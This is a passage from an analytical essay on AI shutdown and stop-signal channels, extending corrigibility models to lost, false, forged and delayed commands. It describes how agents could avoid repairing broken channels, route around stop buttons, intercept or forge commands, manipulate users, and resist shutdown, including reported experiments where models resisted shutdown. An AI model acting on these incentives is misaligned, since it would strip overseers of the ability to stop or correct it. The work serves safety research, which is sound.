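| 100% | 86% | 9.5% |

Missed reports hardly matter when interruptions are rare. But if b is interrupted in 90% of steps and more than a tenth of those interruptions go unreported, a learns to choose 1. If b is interrupted in 99% of steps, a learns to choose 1 even when fewer than 1% of the interruptions go unreported. Since θ has to approach 1, reports from a state in which people always press the button must become ever more reliable as training continues. Agent b may eventually adapt and choose 1 as well, which is harmless in this game but would be harmful if matching on 0 gave a higher reward.

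False reports of interruptions distort what an agent learns if they depend on what happened in the step. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that an agent that discards every step leading to a certain state will conclude that it can never reach that state. Suppose Bob's car is behind Adam's and treats hard braking by Adam's car as a sign of an interruption. Bob's car then also discards the steps in which Adam's car braked hard without being interrupted, and learns that following closely is safe.

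El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that their definition protects learning even from operators who interrupt agents in the worst possible way, which would include an outsider who forges stop commands. However, the protection for independent learners assumes honest reports. An attacker could teach Bob's car to tailgate, without stopping anyone, by forging a report whenever close following ends badly.

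## Keeping, testing and repairing the channel

Forged reports, frayed wires and flat batteries keep doing damage while nobody notices them. The agent can often notice first because it is at the receiving end of the channel. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent to tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least to tell its programmers about the damage. The calculations below extend the published models, except for the figures from Carey's games.

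A utility-indifferent agent has no dependable reason to repair a fault in the channel or report it. If the fault comes after the agent has observed the press, as with excavators that ignore a stop signal, Theorem 6 applies and the agent will not sacrifice any utility to repair it. Even if reporting the fault requires no sacrifice, the agent has no reason to prefer reporting, because it expects the same utility if it stays silent.

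If the fault comes before the observation, the agent may prefer not to report it. In the earlier example with two worlds worth 10 and 4, suppose people press only in the better world and one press in ten is lost. A repair then lowers the agent's expected utility from 4.55 to 4, so the agent would give up as much as 0.55 to stop the programmers from finding the fault. If people press only in the worse world, it would give up the same amount to have the fault repaired.

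The robot in the off-switch game does better on this point. As long as it waits for the person's decision, waiting is worth (1 − φ)p − λn, so repairing a channel that loses stops is worth λn to it and repairing one that produces false stops is worth φp. With p = 9 and n = 1, repairing a channel that loses a fifth of all stops is worth 0.2, and repairing one that wrongly stops a tenth of good plans is worth 0.9. But the robot's incentive to fix lost stops shrinks as it grows more confident. Once it is 99.9% sure of a plan worth 10 or −10, n is 0.01 and the first repair is worth only 0.002, so the robot has little incentive to make it even if its confidence is misplaced and the person badly needs the repair.

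### A module that overrides the agent

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey proposes that the agent should not control whether it is stopped. Carey compares several versions of the game in which one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function. Without a stop button, the person loses on average whatever she does.

Adding a button that the robot may choose to obey changes nothing, because the robot judges the order to stop by the same faulty reward function and carries on. If the robot is hard-coded to stop on command, the human can get 0.9 on average. She tells it to take a safe option worth 1, and if it takes the other option, she shuts it down and loses nothing.

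The override works only while it can reach the robot, and a faulty robot that knows a way around the button takes it. Carey tries giving the robot a reward for shutting down. If this reward is large, the robot shuts down even when its reward function is right, and the game is worth nothing to the human. If it equals what the robot would have earned by carrying on, the human wins 0.9 again when the detour earns the robot slightly less than the direct path, but loses when the detour earns it slightly more.

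Making the robot exactly indifferent often leaves its choice undefined. Designers could have it follow the person's orders whenever it is indifferent. But Carey points out that the robot would be indifferent in every situation where it could shut down, so it would defer to the person in all of them and lose the autonomy it was built for.

Carey concludes that the shutdown button should not depend on the rest of the system being free of errors, and sets out three conditions for a better design:

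1. A small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, watches for shutdown commands and can override the agent's actions.
2. The agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The agent has some small incentive to keep it.

All three should hold even if the designers made large mistakes in the reward function, the agent's prior beliefs or its list of available actions. Carey considers such a system feasible but presents it as a goal and does not build one.

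The third condition is the hardest to combine with that demand for robustness. Suppose the designers add a reward of 0.1 for keeping the module. If a sign error reverses the whole reward function, as in Carey's game, the 0.1 becomes a penalty and the robot has a reason to remove the module. The incentive would have to come from a part of the agent that the error can't affect, and engineers would have to verify that part as well. The reward may also be too small. If the agent could gain 0.5 by using the module's parts for something else, a reward of 0.1 won't prevent that, and nobody can say in advance how much an agent with an unknown error might expect to gain.

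Soares and colleagues object more generally to rewards and penalties of this kind. An agent that wants to avoid shutdown and faces a penalty for blocking the button has a reason to search for ways of blocking it that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. Carey's second condition answers the objection, because an agent with no incentive to remove the module has no reason to search for ways around a penalty. The third condition then only has to make an otherwise indifferent agent prefer to keep the module.

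### What a proof about the module leaves out

Verification here means a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. For the shutdown module, the specification might require the module to block every further action by the agent whenever the input reads "stop". Such a proof covers part of the reception stage and the first moment of execution. It can't establish that the input reads "stop" whenever the person wants the agent to stop, or that blocking the agent's actions halts processes the agent has already started.

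Suppose the operator can reach the button in 95% of emergencies, the radio delivers 98% of presses, and the relay that cuts the power works 99% of the time. The whole chain then stops the agent in 92.2% of emergencies with a perfect module, and in 92.1% with a module that fails once in a thousand presses. On these numbers, the engineers would do more good by giving the operator a second button than by perfecting the module.

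The comparison slightly understates the value of verification, because software errors are seldom random. A module might pass every test but fail whenever the machine is overloaded, which may well be when someone needs it. A proof rules out this pattern, which a measured failure rate can hide.

Carey's conditions concern the agent's incentives towards the module, so they don't protect the signal's path to it. An agent could leave the module untouched and still block the signal by parking a lorry in front of the aerial. The route around the button raises the same problem, since the robot never tampers with the button but stays away from the place where the button works.

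### How much testing is enough

Somebody therefore has to test the whole chain from time to time. If the agent does it, designers have to decide how much the agent should value the channel. Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. They rule out only preserving it "at all costs", because the agent might then never stop checking.

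This example shows when ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would end the checking. Suppose the channel has a 1% chance of being faulty, a test catches a fault 90% of the time, and each test costs 1. An undetected fault causes a loss of one million, but the agent can repair a detected one for free. If the tests are independent, each clean result makes a fault about ten times less likely, and another test is worth 90% of the remaining expected loss.

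| Clean tests so far | Chance of a fault | Expected loss | Value of one more test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,009 | 908 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 101 | 91 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 0.0001% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

After four clean tests, the agent goes back to work because a fifth test is worth less than the work it would delay. An agent that gives the channel absolute priority would keep testing forever, because each test makes a fault less likely but never rules it out, and the agent values even the tiniest reduction in that chance above any amount of other work.

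Designers can give the channel a very large weight without paralysing the agent, as long as the weight is finite. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds only one test. If the loss were a trillion instead of a million, the agent would stop testing after ten clean tests.

They must also ensure that the loss counts in the agent's own utility. Suppose the fault is in the excavators, the million is lost only if someone presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.2. A purely indifferent agent runs no tests. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest making a small deliberate error in the correction. If that error is 0.001, the million counts for 0.2 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 200. The first test is then worth 1.8 and the second 0.18, so the agent tests once.

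The four tests are convincing only if they are independent. Suppose instead that the test always finds nine out of ten kinds of fault and can never find the tenth. The first clean test still reduces the expected loss to 1,009, but the next three do not reduce it further. An agent that wrongly believes the tests are independent will think it has reduced the expected loss to 1. It would do far better to run a different kind of test.

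Carey describes how a robot with a faulty list of actions can pass a check that was supposed to test that list. In the check, which Milli and colleagues proposed, the robot obeys every order for a while and then measures how well its model of the person would have predicted her orders. If the predictions are good, it starts acting on its own judgement. Otherwise it defers to her permanently. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a certain good action from a bad one and always carries out the bad one. The person keeps ordering the good action, the robot registers the action it expected, and it gets a perfect score because the check relies on the same faulty list. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can go on to ignore every shutdown order.

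The most convincing test of a stop button is to press it and see whether everything stops, but this interrupts the work. Sending a test signal down the line without halting anything avoids the interruption but leaves the last stage, the halt itself, untested.

Test results also go out of date. Suppose a channel breaks with probability 0.001 per day, a broken channel does 20 units of expected harm per day, and a test finds every fault but is itself as bad as 1 unit of harm. Testing every T days then adds 1/T units per day. A new fault goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, which adds about 0.001 × 20 × T/2 = 0.01T units per day. The total is smallest at T = 10. If a broken channel did a hundred times as much harm, daily tests would be best.

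### What an acknowledgement can settle

An acknowledgement tests the channel during an actual stop, when it matters. But it travels over the same kind of line as the command, so it can also get lost, and the two generals problem seems to show that every confirmation would need its own confirmation.

Two generals on separate hills can win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture any messenger they send. General A proposes a dawn attack but won't attack without knowing that B received the proposal. B sends a confirmation but won't attack without knowing that it arrived. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan worked with five delivered messages and none worked with fewer. The sender of the fifth attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always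 attack together, the other must attack even if it didn't arrive. Four messages were therefore enough, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out every other number above zero, and with no messages B never hears of the plan.

The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages can get lost, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them (Theorem 5).

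A thousand levels of mutual knowledge can be very different from infinitely many, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. Two players have to coordinate, only one of them learns which of two games they are playing, and their computers confirm every message automatically until one gets lost. Suppose one message in ten gets lost. A player who gets no reply knows that either the last message was lost, with probability 0.1, or the reply was, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The other player therefore probably (53%) never got the message, however many had arrived before. A player who fears acting alone will hold back at that point, which gives the other a reason to hold back one step later, and so on up the chain. According to *Faulty Communication*, the failure to coordinate persists with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

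A stop command usually avoids this problem because it doesn't require the parties to act together. The agent can halt as soon as it receives the command, and halting before the operator knows the command arrived does no harm. One genuine acknowledgement is enough to tell her, and the agent doesn't need to learn that she received it.

If the operator gets no acknowledgement, she can repeat the command. Suppose the line works but loses one message in ten in each direction. Three attempts will then all go unacknowledged in 0.19³ = 0.7% of cases, and in those cases there is still an 85% chance that the agent received at least one of the commands. But if she thought beforehand that the line had a 1% chance of being completely dead, three unacknowledged attempts raise that chance to about 60%, so by then she should be on her way to the machine.

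The problem returns if the agent insists on being certain before it stops. Suppose it guards against false stops by asking "Do you really mean it?" and waiting for a yes. Three messages then have to arrive instead of one, and at the same loss rate a single attempt succeeds only 73% of the time. If the agent also wanted to be sure that she knew it was about to stop, it would face the two generals' problem and might never stop.

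Some stops require coordination. If two cranes are lifting one girder and only one halts, the girder may fall. Halpern and Moses show that no protocol over a line that loses messages can guarantee that the second crane will ever stop once the first has stopped. They add that a protocol can achieve this with high probability, which may be enough for a building site.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a variant of the mail game in which a mediator informs both players directly, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. For the cranes, the operator would radio both at once instead of letting one pass the order on. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, a joint stop is worth 100, and a crane that stops alone causes a loss of 1,000. If the other crane stops whenever it receives the order, a crane that receives the order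 gains 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89 on average by stopping. The average gain is positive as long as fewer than one message in eleven gets lost.

If the line never loses a message and delivers each one within a fixed time, near-simultaneous action is easy. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) explains that one general can send the order and attack at once, and the other can attack on receipt. Even then, the order never becomes common knowledge if the delivery time is slightly uncertain and the message doesn't say when it was sent. With a delay of up to one second, each further level of one side knowing that the other knows takes another second. If the two sides share a clock and the message includes the time of sending, the order becomes common knowledge one second after that time, because both sides then know that it has arrived and that the other knows this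 too.

### Permissions that run out

A shared clock helps even when messages get lost. Halpern and Moses remark that if everyone can read the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, without any message. They don't apply this to shutdown, but a stop-by-default channel can use it. The operator gives the agent permission to run until five. If she sends nothing more, both know at five that the permission has lapsed. She needs no acknowledgement, but she must allow for error in the agent's clock and be confident that the agent will stop when its time is up.

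To keep the agent working, she has to renew the permission regularly. Each renewal that arrives also shows that the channel still works, whereas if the agent continues by default, a dead channel may go unnoticed until someone needs it. The drawback is that the agent occasionally stops by mistake. Suppose she sends one renewal per minute and one in a hundred gets lost, independently of the others. If a permission lasts three minutes, the agent stops by mistake only when three renewals in a row get lost.

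| Each permission lasts | Average time between false stops | Longest delay after she stops renewing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| 2 minutes | 7 days | 2 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1.9 years | 3 minutes |

Real losses come in clusters, so the last column is more reliable than the middle one. A radio link that fails for twenty minutes every month will stop the agent each time under any of these settings.

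If a crane is swinging its load towards someone, three minutes is too long to wait for the agent's permission to expire. The operator can therefore send an explicit stop as well as withholding the next renewal. The agent stops at once in 99% of cases, and in the rest when its permission expires.

A timer would also let verification achieve more. If the timer sits inside Carey's module, a cut cable or a flat battery keeps permissions from arriving, and the module then triggers a stop. Stops can then be lost only through forged permissions, a faulty clock, a failure in execution, or permissions that nobody meant to send. Unintended permissions can come from a program that keeps renewing them automatically while the operator is locked out of her account, or from an operator who has to press a key every minute and soon does it without looking.

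Renewals give the coffee robot with a fixed goal a reason to repair the channel, because the channel carries its permissions to run. It had no reason to repair a dead stop button. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the operator wants it to run, coffee is worth 10, and a fifth of the permissions are lost for good. The robot's expected value is 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4. A repair would raise this to 8, so the robot would give up as much as 1.6 for one. Forging a permission would raise it to 10, so the designers can rely on the robot's interest in repairs only if forgery is impossible or would lose the robot more than it gains. A utility-indifferent agent has no such interest in repairs, because it expects full compensation for every stop, including those that a broken line causes.

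## What other shutdown results assume about the signal

The person in the off-switch game knows whether the robot's plan is good for her. In practice, an agent often knows something the person doesn't, so she may stop a good plan without making a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber and colleagues, studies this case. The calculations with faults here also extend the published models and do not appear in the papers.

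### A person who lacks information

A person asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them. Not running it is worth 0.

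| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. The person has to judge by averages. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The overall value is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is then worth (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 on average. Modern code is worth 5 half the time and 0 when she refuses, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant therefore bypasses the off switch for half of all jobs, even though it wants what she wants and she reasons perfectly.

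When the code is legacy, her answers are always wrong. She refuses when running it would be worth 3 and agrees when running it would lose 1. For the assistant, this is as bad as a channel that inverts every message, even though her reply always takes effect under the rules of the game.

Suppose her replies can fail, with stops lost at rate λ and false stops occurring at rate φ. For modern code, p and n are both 2.5, so asking is worth 2.5 × (1 − λ − φ), while running the code unasked and giving up are both worth 0. The assistant therefore keeps asking as long as λ + φ is below 1. At 1, a reply carries no information about her decision. The assistant tolerates this many faults because, without her reply, it values running modern code and giving up equally. If success on version 2.0 were worth 15 instead of 5, the assistant would stop asking once φ exceeded 1/3, even with no lost stops.

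The paper's general result (Proposition 4.3) has two parts. If the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always ask her without losing anything. If the assistant knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to ask. Only the second part still holds if the line is faulty. Faults can't make asking more useful, so an assistant that had no need to ask still has none. The first part can fail because false stops may make asking worse than not asking.

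Giving the person more information can also make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three equally likely versions, type A code is worth 1, −2 and 3 on versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and type B code is worth −5, 3 and 3. The assistant asks about both types if the person sees only the first digit of her version number, but only about type B if she sees the whole number. However, the questions it gives up were fragile. With no lost stops, the less informed person's assistant asks about type A only while φ is below 1/3, whereas the better informed person's assistant asks about type B until φ reaches 5/6.

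Garber and colleagues also let the assistant and the person exchange messages before they act. In one example, the assistant is in either one of two rare, high-stakes situations or a common, low-stakes one, and the person has some information of her own. If the assistant can't send messages, it always asks, and the average value is 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to tell her which rare situation has arisen and acts without asking in the common one, which raises the average value to 9.75. With three messages, it can describe its situation completely and can go back to always asking. If each rare situation has a probability of 1%, limiting the assistant to two messages reduces the share of cases in which it asks from 100% to 2%.

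With the payoffs as printed, the assistant could also earn 9.75 by always asking and using the same message for the common situation and one of the rare ones. Raising a single payoff in the common situation by half breaks this tie, so the finding stands. The messages form a second channel that can fail. In the amended example, the assistant goes back to always asking once the line garbles more than about 32% of its messages, so here a worse line produces more deference. Another example in the paper shows that restricting the messages the person can send may also reduce deference.

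### Delivery as part of the definition

Carey and Everitt define control by what happens when the person asks for a shutdown, not by what the agent wants. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the person's request is "shut down", the agent and its sub-agents shut down with probability 1. This must hold even if something outside the model sets the request, so it covers requests that she would never make.
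- *Vigilance*: she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can see, she should expect continuing to be worse for her. She may ask more often than necessary.
- *Caution*: a shutdown would not leave her below a neutral level of 0 on average. This excludes agents that make themselves indispensable.

Such an agent never leaves the person below the neutral level on average (Proposition 6). Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore always at least as good as stopping, which is worth at least 0 by the third condition.

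These conditions cover all four stages of the stop channel. A person who can't reach the button when she needs it doesn't count as vigilant, and a command that gets lost on the way violates obedience. An engineer who uses this definition therefore can't call an agent corrigible if it fails to stop, even when the radio is at fault. Hardly any agent with a real stop channel will qualify as corrigible.

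Carey and Everitt require certainty deliberately. They prove that if obedience fails with any positive probability, some change in the person's values and requests would make the agent arbitrarily harmful to her (Lemma 23). The proof attaches a penalty to continuing after a stop request. Because the agent continues with positive probability, a large enough penalty outweighs everything else, though it must be larger when that probability is smaller.

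If the possible harm has a limit, the guarantee weakens gradually as more shutdown requests are lost. Suppose that with a perfect channel the agent is worth 5 to the person, that she asks for a shutdown in one case in ten, and that carrying on after a request does her an average harm of 1,000. Losing a fraction λ of her requests then reduces the agent's value by 0.1 × λ × 1,000, so its value stays above the neutral level as long as λ is below 5%.

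Random false stops do no harm to the guarantee at all. If a share φ of the cases without a request end in a shutdown anyway, the agent's value is (1 − φ) times its value with a perfect channel plus φ times the value of always stopping. Neither value is negative, so their average isn't either. This reverses the pattern in the off-switch game, because the guarantee concerns harm to the person and not the robot's reason to wait. (Caution is itself an average, so false stops that strike at the worst moments, such as when a crane has a load in the air, can still break the guarantee.)

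Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that picks the most rewarding policy among those that satisfy all three conditions. On a continue-by-default channel that loses requests, this leaves only agents that also shut down when they receive no signal, like the coffee robot with a very large penalty. On a stop-by-default channel, the agent can work whenever it receives permission. When the person wants a shutdown, nobody sends permission, so the agent always stops. The algorithm can produce a useful and perfectly obedient agent on an unreliable channel, as long as permissions can't be forged and the shutdown itself works. Its main difficulty is that vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person, and designers who could specify that precisely would have much less need for a stop button.

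An agent could also stop at the right times without being asked. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it stops whenever, given what the person can see, stopping would be better for her. Together with caution, this again guarantees that the agent never leaves her below the neutral level on average. Because the definition doesn't mention requests, an agent that meets it without listening to her would still meet it if her requests never arrived.

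However, such an agent can take control away from her. The paper's example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wants and does the opposite of what she says. This benefits her until she changes her mind and simply wants to be obeyed. She would then lose 1, whereas she would have lost nothing if the chatbot had shut down.

Shutdown alignment also doesn't remove the need for the channel when the agent is still uncertain about what she wants. Carey and Everitt prove that if a cautious agent of this kind controls its own shutdown and doesn't always shut down, it can be shutdown aligned only if it stops on every request she actually makes (Theorem 10). If requests get lost on the way to such an agent, it must either always shut down or sometimes keep running when it should stop.

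### Rewarding the agent for waiting

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes the agent wait for the person regardless of what it expects her answer to be worth. The agent has five separate objectives, each with a smaller weight than the one before:

1. It gets 1 for waiting for the person's decision and −1 for acting or switching itself off without asking.
2. It loses value if its action changes the expected working of the off switch.
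3. It gets 1 for telling only the truth and −1 otherwise.
4. It loses value for actions that greatly change what it could achieve later.
5. It gets the ordinary reward for its task.

The weights ensure that the task can never outweigh waiting. Suppose deference has a weight of 10, the task has a weight of 0.1, and the agent faces the stop-by-default channel that loses 20% of approvals. If the agent bypassed the switch, it would gain 0.8 in task reward, which is 0.08 after weighting, and lose 20 in deference. It therefore waits, whereas the robot in the off-switch game bypassed the same switch.

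In the one-round game, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits (Theorem 1). The proof compares waiting with acting under the most unfavourable task rewards, so it holds for any λ and φ, including whatever values the agent believes they have. This is an advantage over the off-switch game, where a false belief about the line could by itself end deference.

But the first objective rewards the agent for waiting, whether or not it then stops. If the person answers "off" but the agent receives "on", it carries out the plan and still gets its full reward for deference. If every answer were inverted, the agent would wait each time and then do the opposite of what the person decided.

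The second objective doesn't help with this, because every switch passes its test. The paper counts a switch as working if an agent that waits and receives "off" ends up in a shutdown state, but it defines the shutdown states to include every state reached this way. Even if the agent kept running after "off", the resulting state would count as a shutdown.

Designers could define the shutdown states independently, for example as those in which all motors and processes have stopped. The objective would then give the agent a reason not to break a working switch. It would also give the agent a reason not to repair a broken one, because it penalises any change in how well the switch is expected to work. Penalising only deterioration would remove that reason, but it wouldn't reward repairs.

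Nayebi also gives error bounds for agents that have learned their objectives imperfectly. In one round, the probability of failure is at most C × ε, where ε combines errors in the learned objectives with errors in planning, and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. With C = 1.5 and ε = 0.002, the bound is 0.3%. Failure means that the agent acts or switches off without asking, lies, or takes an action with more impact than necessary. A lost stop command doesn't count as a failure, so if the line loses one in ten, the bound remains 0.3% even though one stop command in ten fails to stop the agent.

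The version for many rounds also requires three safety margins to each exceed 2γ / (1 − γ) times the largest total reward possible in one round, where γ is the discount factor per round. One of these margins is at most the weight on low impact. The largest total reward is more than four times that weight, because it includes that weight and three larger ones. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ / (1 − γ) is below 1, which requires γ to be below 1/9. An agent that discounts this steeply hardly plans ahead. Nayebi acknowledges a difficulty for γ of 1/2 or more and suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

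In this version, a meter between 0 and 1 tracks how much control people have lost. The agent's actions must not raise the meter more than doing nothing would. The agent therefore may not cut the wire, but it may let the wire rust, since that would also happen if it did nothing. The paper's bound on the loss of control is weak as well. Across 100 rounds without any of the listed failures, it only limits the probability that the meter ever passes 0.5 to 99.9%.

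Nayebi suggests measuring a language model's deference by the probability it assigns to ending its output. This measure might detect a model that is reluctant to stop, but it wouldn't detect a program the model had already started, which keeps running after the output ends.

### Results that predict resistance

Theorems about when an agent will resist being stopped hold up much better when the channel is faulty. One is Nayebi's impossibility result, which shows that no single reward function can meet all five demands of Soares and colleagues across a broad class of problems. The agent can switch itself off, after which it earns 0 forever. It can also tamper with its reward to earn more than twice the best honest reward at every step. Its reward function wrongly gives a positive score to some catastrophic states. An agent that maximises a single sum of rewards will avoid switching off whenever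 it expects to earn something by continuing. It will tamper if it can, and in some environments it will pass through a catastrophe to reach a larger reward.

The proof includes no command from a person. Switching off is one of the agent's own actions, and it always works. Suppose instead that it failed with probability λ. If continuing is worth V > 0 and being off is worth 0, trying to switch off is worth λV, which is less than V for any λ below 1. The agent would lose less by trying than it does when switching off always works, but it would still prefer to continue, so the impossibility result stands.

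Elliott Thornley's theorem, as Thorstad presents it, concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it plans by working backwards from later choices, and that it doesn't care about manipulating the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

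With a faulty button, an agent that maximises expected utility gains the following by preventing a press:

(reduction in the chance of a press) × (1 − λ − φ) × (value of running − value of being off)

This is positive as long as λ + φ is below 1, so faults weaken the incentive, as they did for the coffee robot, but don't reverse it. Thornley's agent is indifferent to tampering itself, so even a tiny gain determines its choice.

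A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad also discusses, concerns agents in situations they never met in training. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that led to the best behaviour during training. If a reward function favours shutting down in the new situation, swapping its rewards for being shut down and for a state the agent can keep revisiting makes it favour continuing to run, provided the agent values later rewards almost as much as earlier ones. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to have learned to shut down.

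This theorem doesn't involve a signal either, because shutting down is again an action that always works. Thorstad objects to the assumption about learning. He argues that training does constrain behaviour in new situations, since a model that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes will probably not steal an albino one, even though it has never seen one. He agrees that including many shutdown requests in training would be safer. By the same reasoning, that training should include requests that arrive late, twice or damaged, since an agent that has only received perfect requests may not recognise a faulty one.

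Thorstad also objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to shut down. An urgent request to stop gives the agent evidence that continuing would be catastrophic, so if it cares about the consequences, it may then prefer to shut down. If it also cares about respecting people's wishes, it has a further reason to shut down.

This reply depends on the request arriving and on false alarms being rare. Suppose continuing is worth 10 in ordinary cases and −10,000 in a catastrophe, which has a one in 10,000 chance of happening. Suppose also that people request a shutdown in every catastrophe. If no requests get lost, the agent complies as long as fewer than about 10% of ordinary cases produce a false request. If half of the genuine requests get lost, the limit falls to 5%, because a smaller share of the requests that arrive are genuine.

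When a request is lost, the agent is still in the situation Thornley's theorem describes, but it is more confident that there is no catastrophe. For example, if one request in ten is lost and none are false, an agent that receives no request lowers its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to about one in 100,000.

Thorstad formulates the shutdown problem in terms of requests. When an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, it should comply with a shutdown request and not try to prevent one. He drops the requirement that the agent never cause a shutdown, since an agent about to do terrible harm might rightly encourage one. The restriction to catastrophes suits his purpose of examining arguments about extreme risks. But practice alarms don't occur in catastrophes, so an agent can ignore all of them and still meet his requirements. Nobody could then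 measure λ before a real emergency.

The agent also has to recognise a request, and wording affects whether it does. Schlatter and colleagues tested an added instruction to comply on the three models that usually resisted shutdown in their experiment. According to Thorstad, it reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. So the same signal can have a very different λ depending on what the agent has read beforehand.

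### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's later proposal tries to remove an agent's motive for resisting shutdown by giving it preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent may prefer a busy hour to an idle hour, but not two busy hours to one busy hour. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in this way on small grids, where the agents collect coins and can delay the end of the game by stepping on a button.

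Two scores measure success. *Neutrality* is highest when the agent brings about every possible length equally often. *Usefulness* compares the coins the agent collects with the best possible result for the same length, averaged over the lengths it brings about. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

A lost stop signal lengthens a history, a false one shortens it, and a delayed one lengthens it slightly. If faults have no other effect, an agent without preferences about the history's length has no reason to break, repair or distrust the channel. In every other design, the agent's incentives depend more on λ, φ and d.

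However, the proposal doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. In the grids, the game simply ends. A real agent that never received its stop command would keep collecting coins, since that is the best it can do in the longer history. A neutral agent will also sometimes press the button. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent steps on the button. The trained agent randomises between the two, so it delays its shutdown about half the time.

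Thorstad mainly objects to the lost performance. Suppose a short game yields one coin and a long one yields a hundred. An agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 coins on average instead of a hundred. Cullen and colleagues know of this problem, and Thorstad reads them as accepting it in return for safer behaviour. He replies that the agent often should prefer longer histories because it can do more good in them. How much performance to give up then depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown without such training, and he finds the evidence on that thin.

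Randomness in the environment creates another problem, which doesn't arise in a fixed grid. The usefulness score averages over cases with a given length, much as a utility-indifferent agent averages over cases without an observed press. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. A full-length run yields 10 coins in one and 4 in the other, and a short run yields 1 coin in both. If people press the button only in the better world, full-length runs happen only in the worse one and yield 4 coins. The best possible average for full-length runs is 10, so the usefulness score is 0.5 × 4/10 + 0.5 × 1/1 = 0.7. If the agent blocks those presses and forges presses in the worse world, full-length runs yield 10 coins and the score rises to 1. Both lengths remain equally common, so neutrality doesn't change. An agent trained on these scores in an uncertain world could therefore learn to intercept commands,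 even though it doesn't care how long it runs.

### When the command changes the goal

All these results are about stopping the agent. Carey and Everitt expect that solving the problem for a single shutdown instruction would provide most of what other corrections need, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist them. This is useful when the update channel is unreliable, because the operator can stop the agent first, install the new goal, compare the copy with the original and try again if it is damaged. The stop channel must be reliable, but the update channel can be mediocre. The method fails for an agent that can't safely pause, such as one that runs an electricity network.

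A running agent has to rely on the message itself. If the message gets lost, the agent keeps its old goal, and neither side can tell from the silence that this has happened. The expiring permissions described earlier can help. If the old goal is valid only until five o'clock, an agent that misses the update makes a false stop at five instead of working towards the wrong goal indefinitely.

An update can also arrive as a different update, which can hardly happen with a simple stop command. An example by Carey and Everitt shows how an agent can make matters worse by trying to correct such errors. A person wants one of three things and tells the agent which. The agent can manipulate her, and may have a reason to, so that her answers shift in a regular way, for example from the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. It then reverses the shift to work out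 what she wants. If it is right about how her answers shift, the result is worth more than 2/3 to her. If they shift in the other direction, the result is worth −2/3. An agent that doesn't manipulate her and does what she says achieves 2/3 in both cases.

In this example the agent causes the distortion, but a mistaken belief about the radio would have the same effect. An agent convinced that the radio scrambles its instructions in a consistent way will "unscramble" instructions that arrived intact and carry out the wrong one every time.

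A forged update may replace the agent's goals altogether. Nayebi considers attackers who can do this and proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility (Proposition 4). The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and builds an agent that misbehaves only if that program halts. A program that could always predict whether such an agent will misbehave could therefore decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

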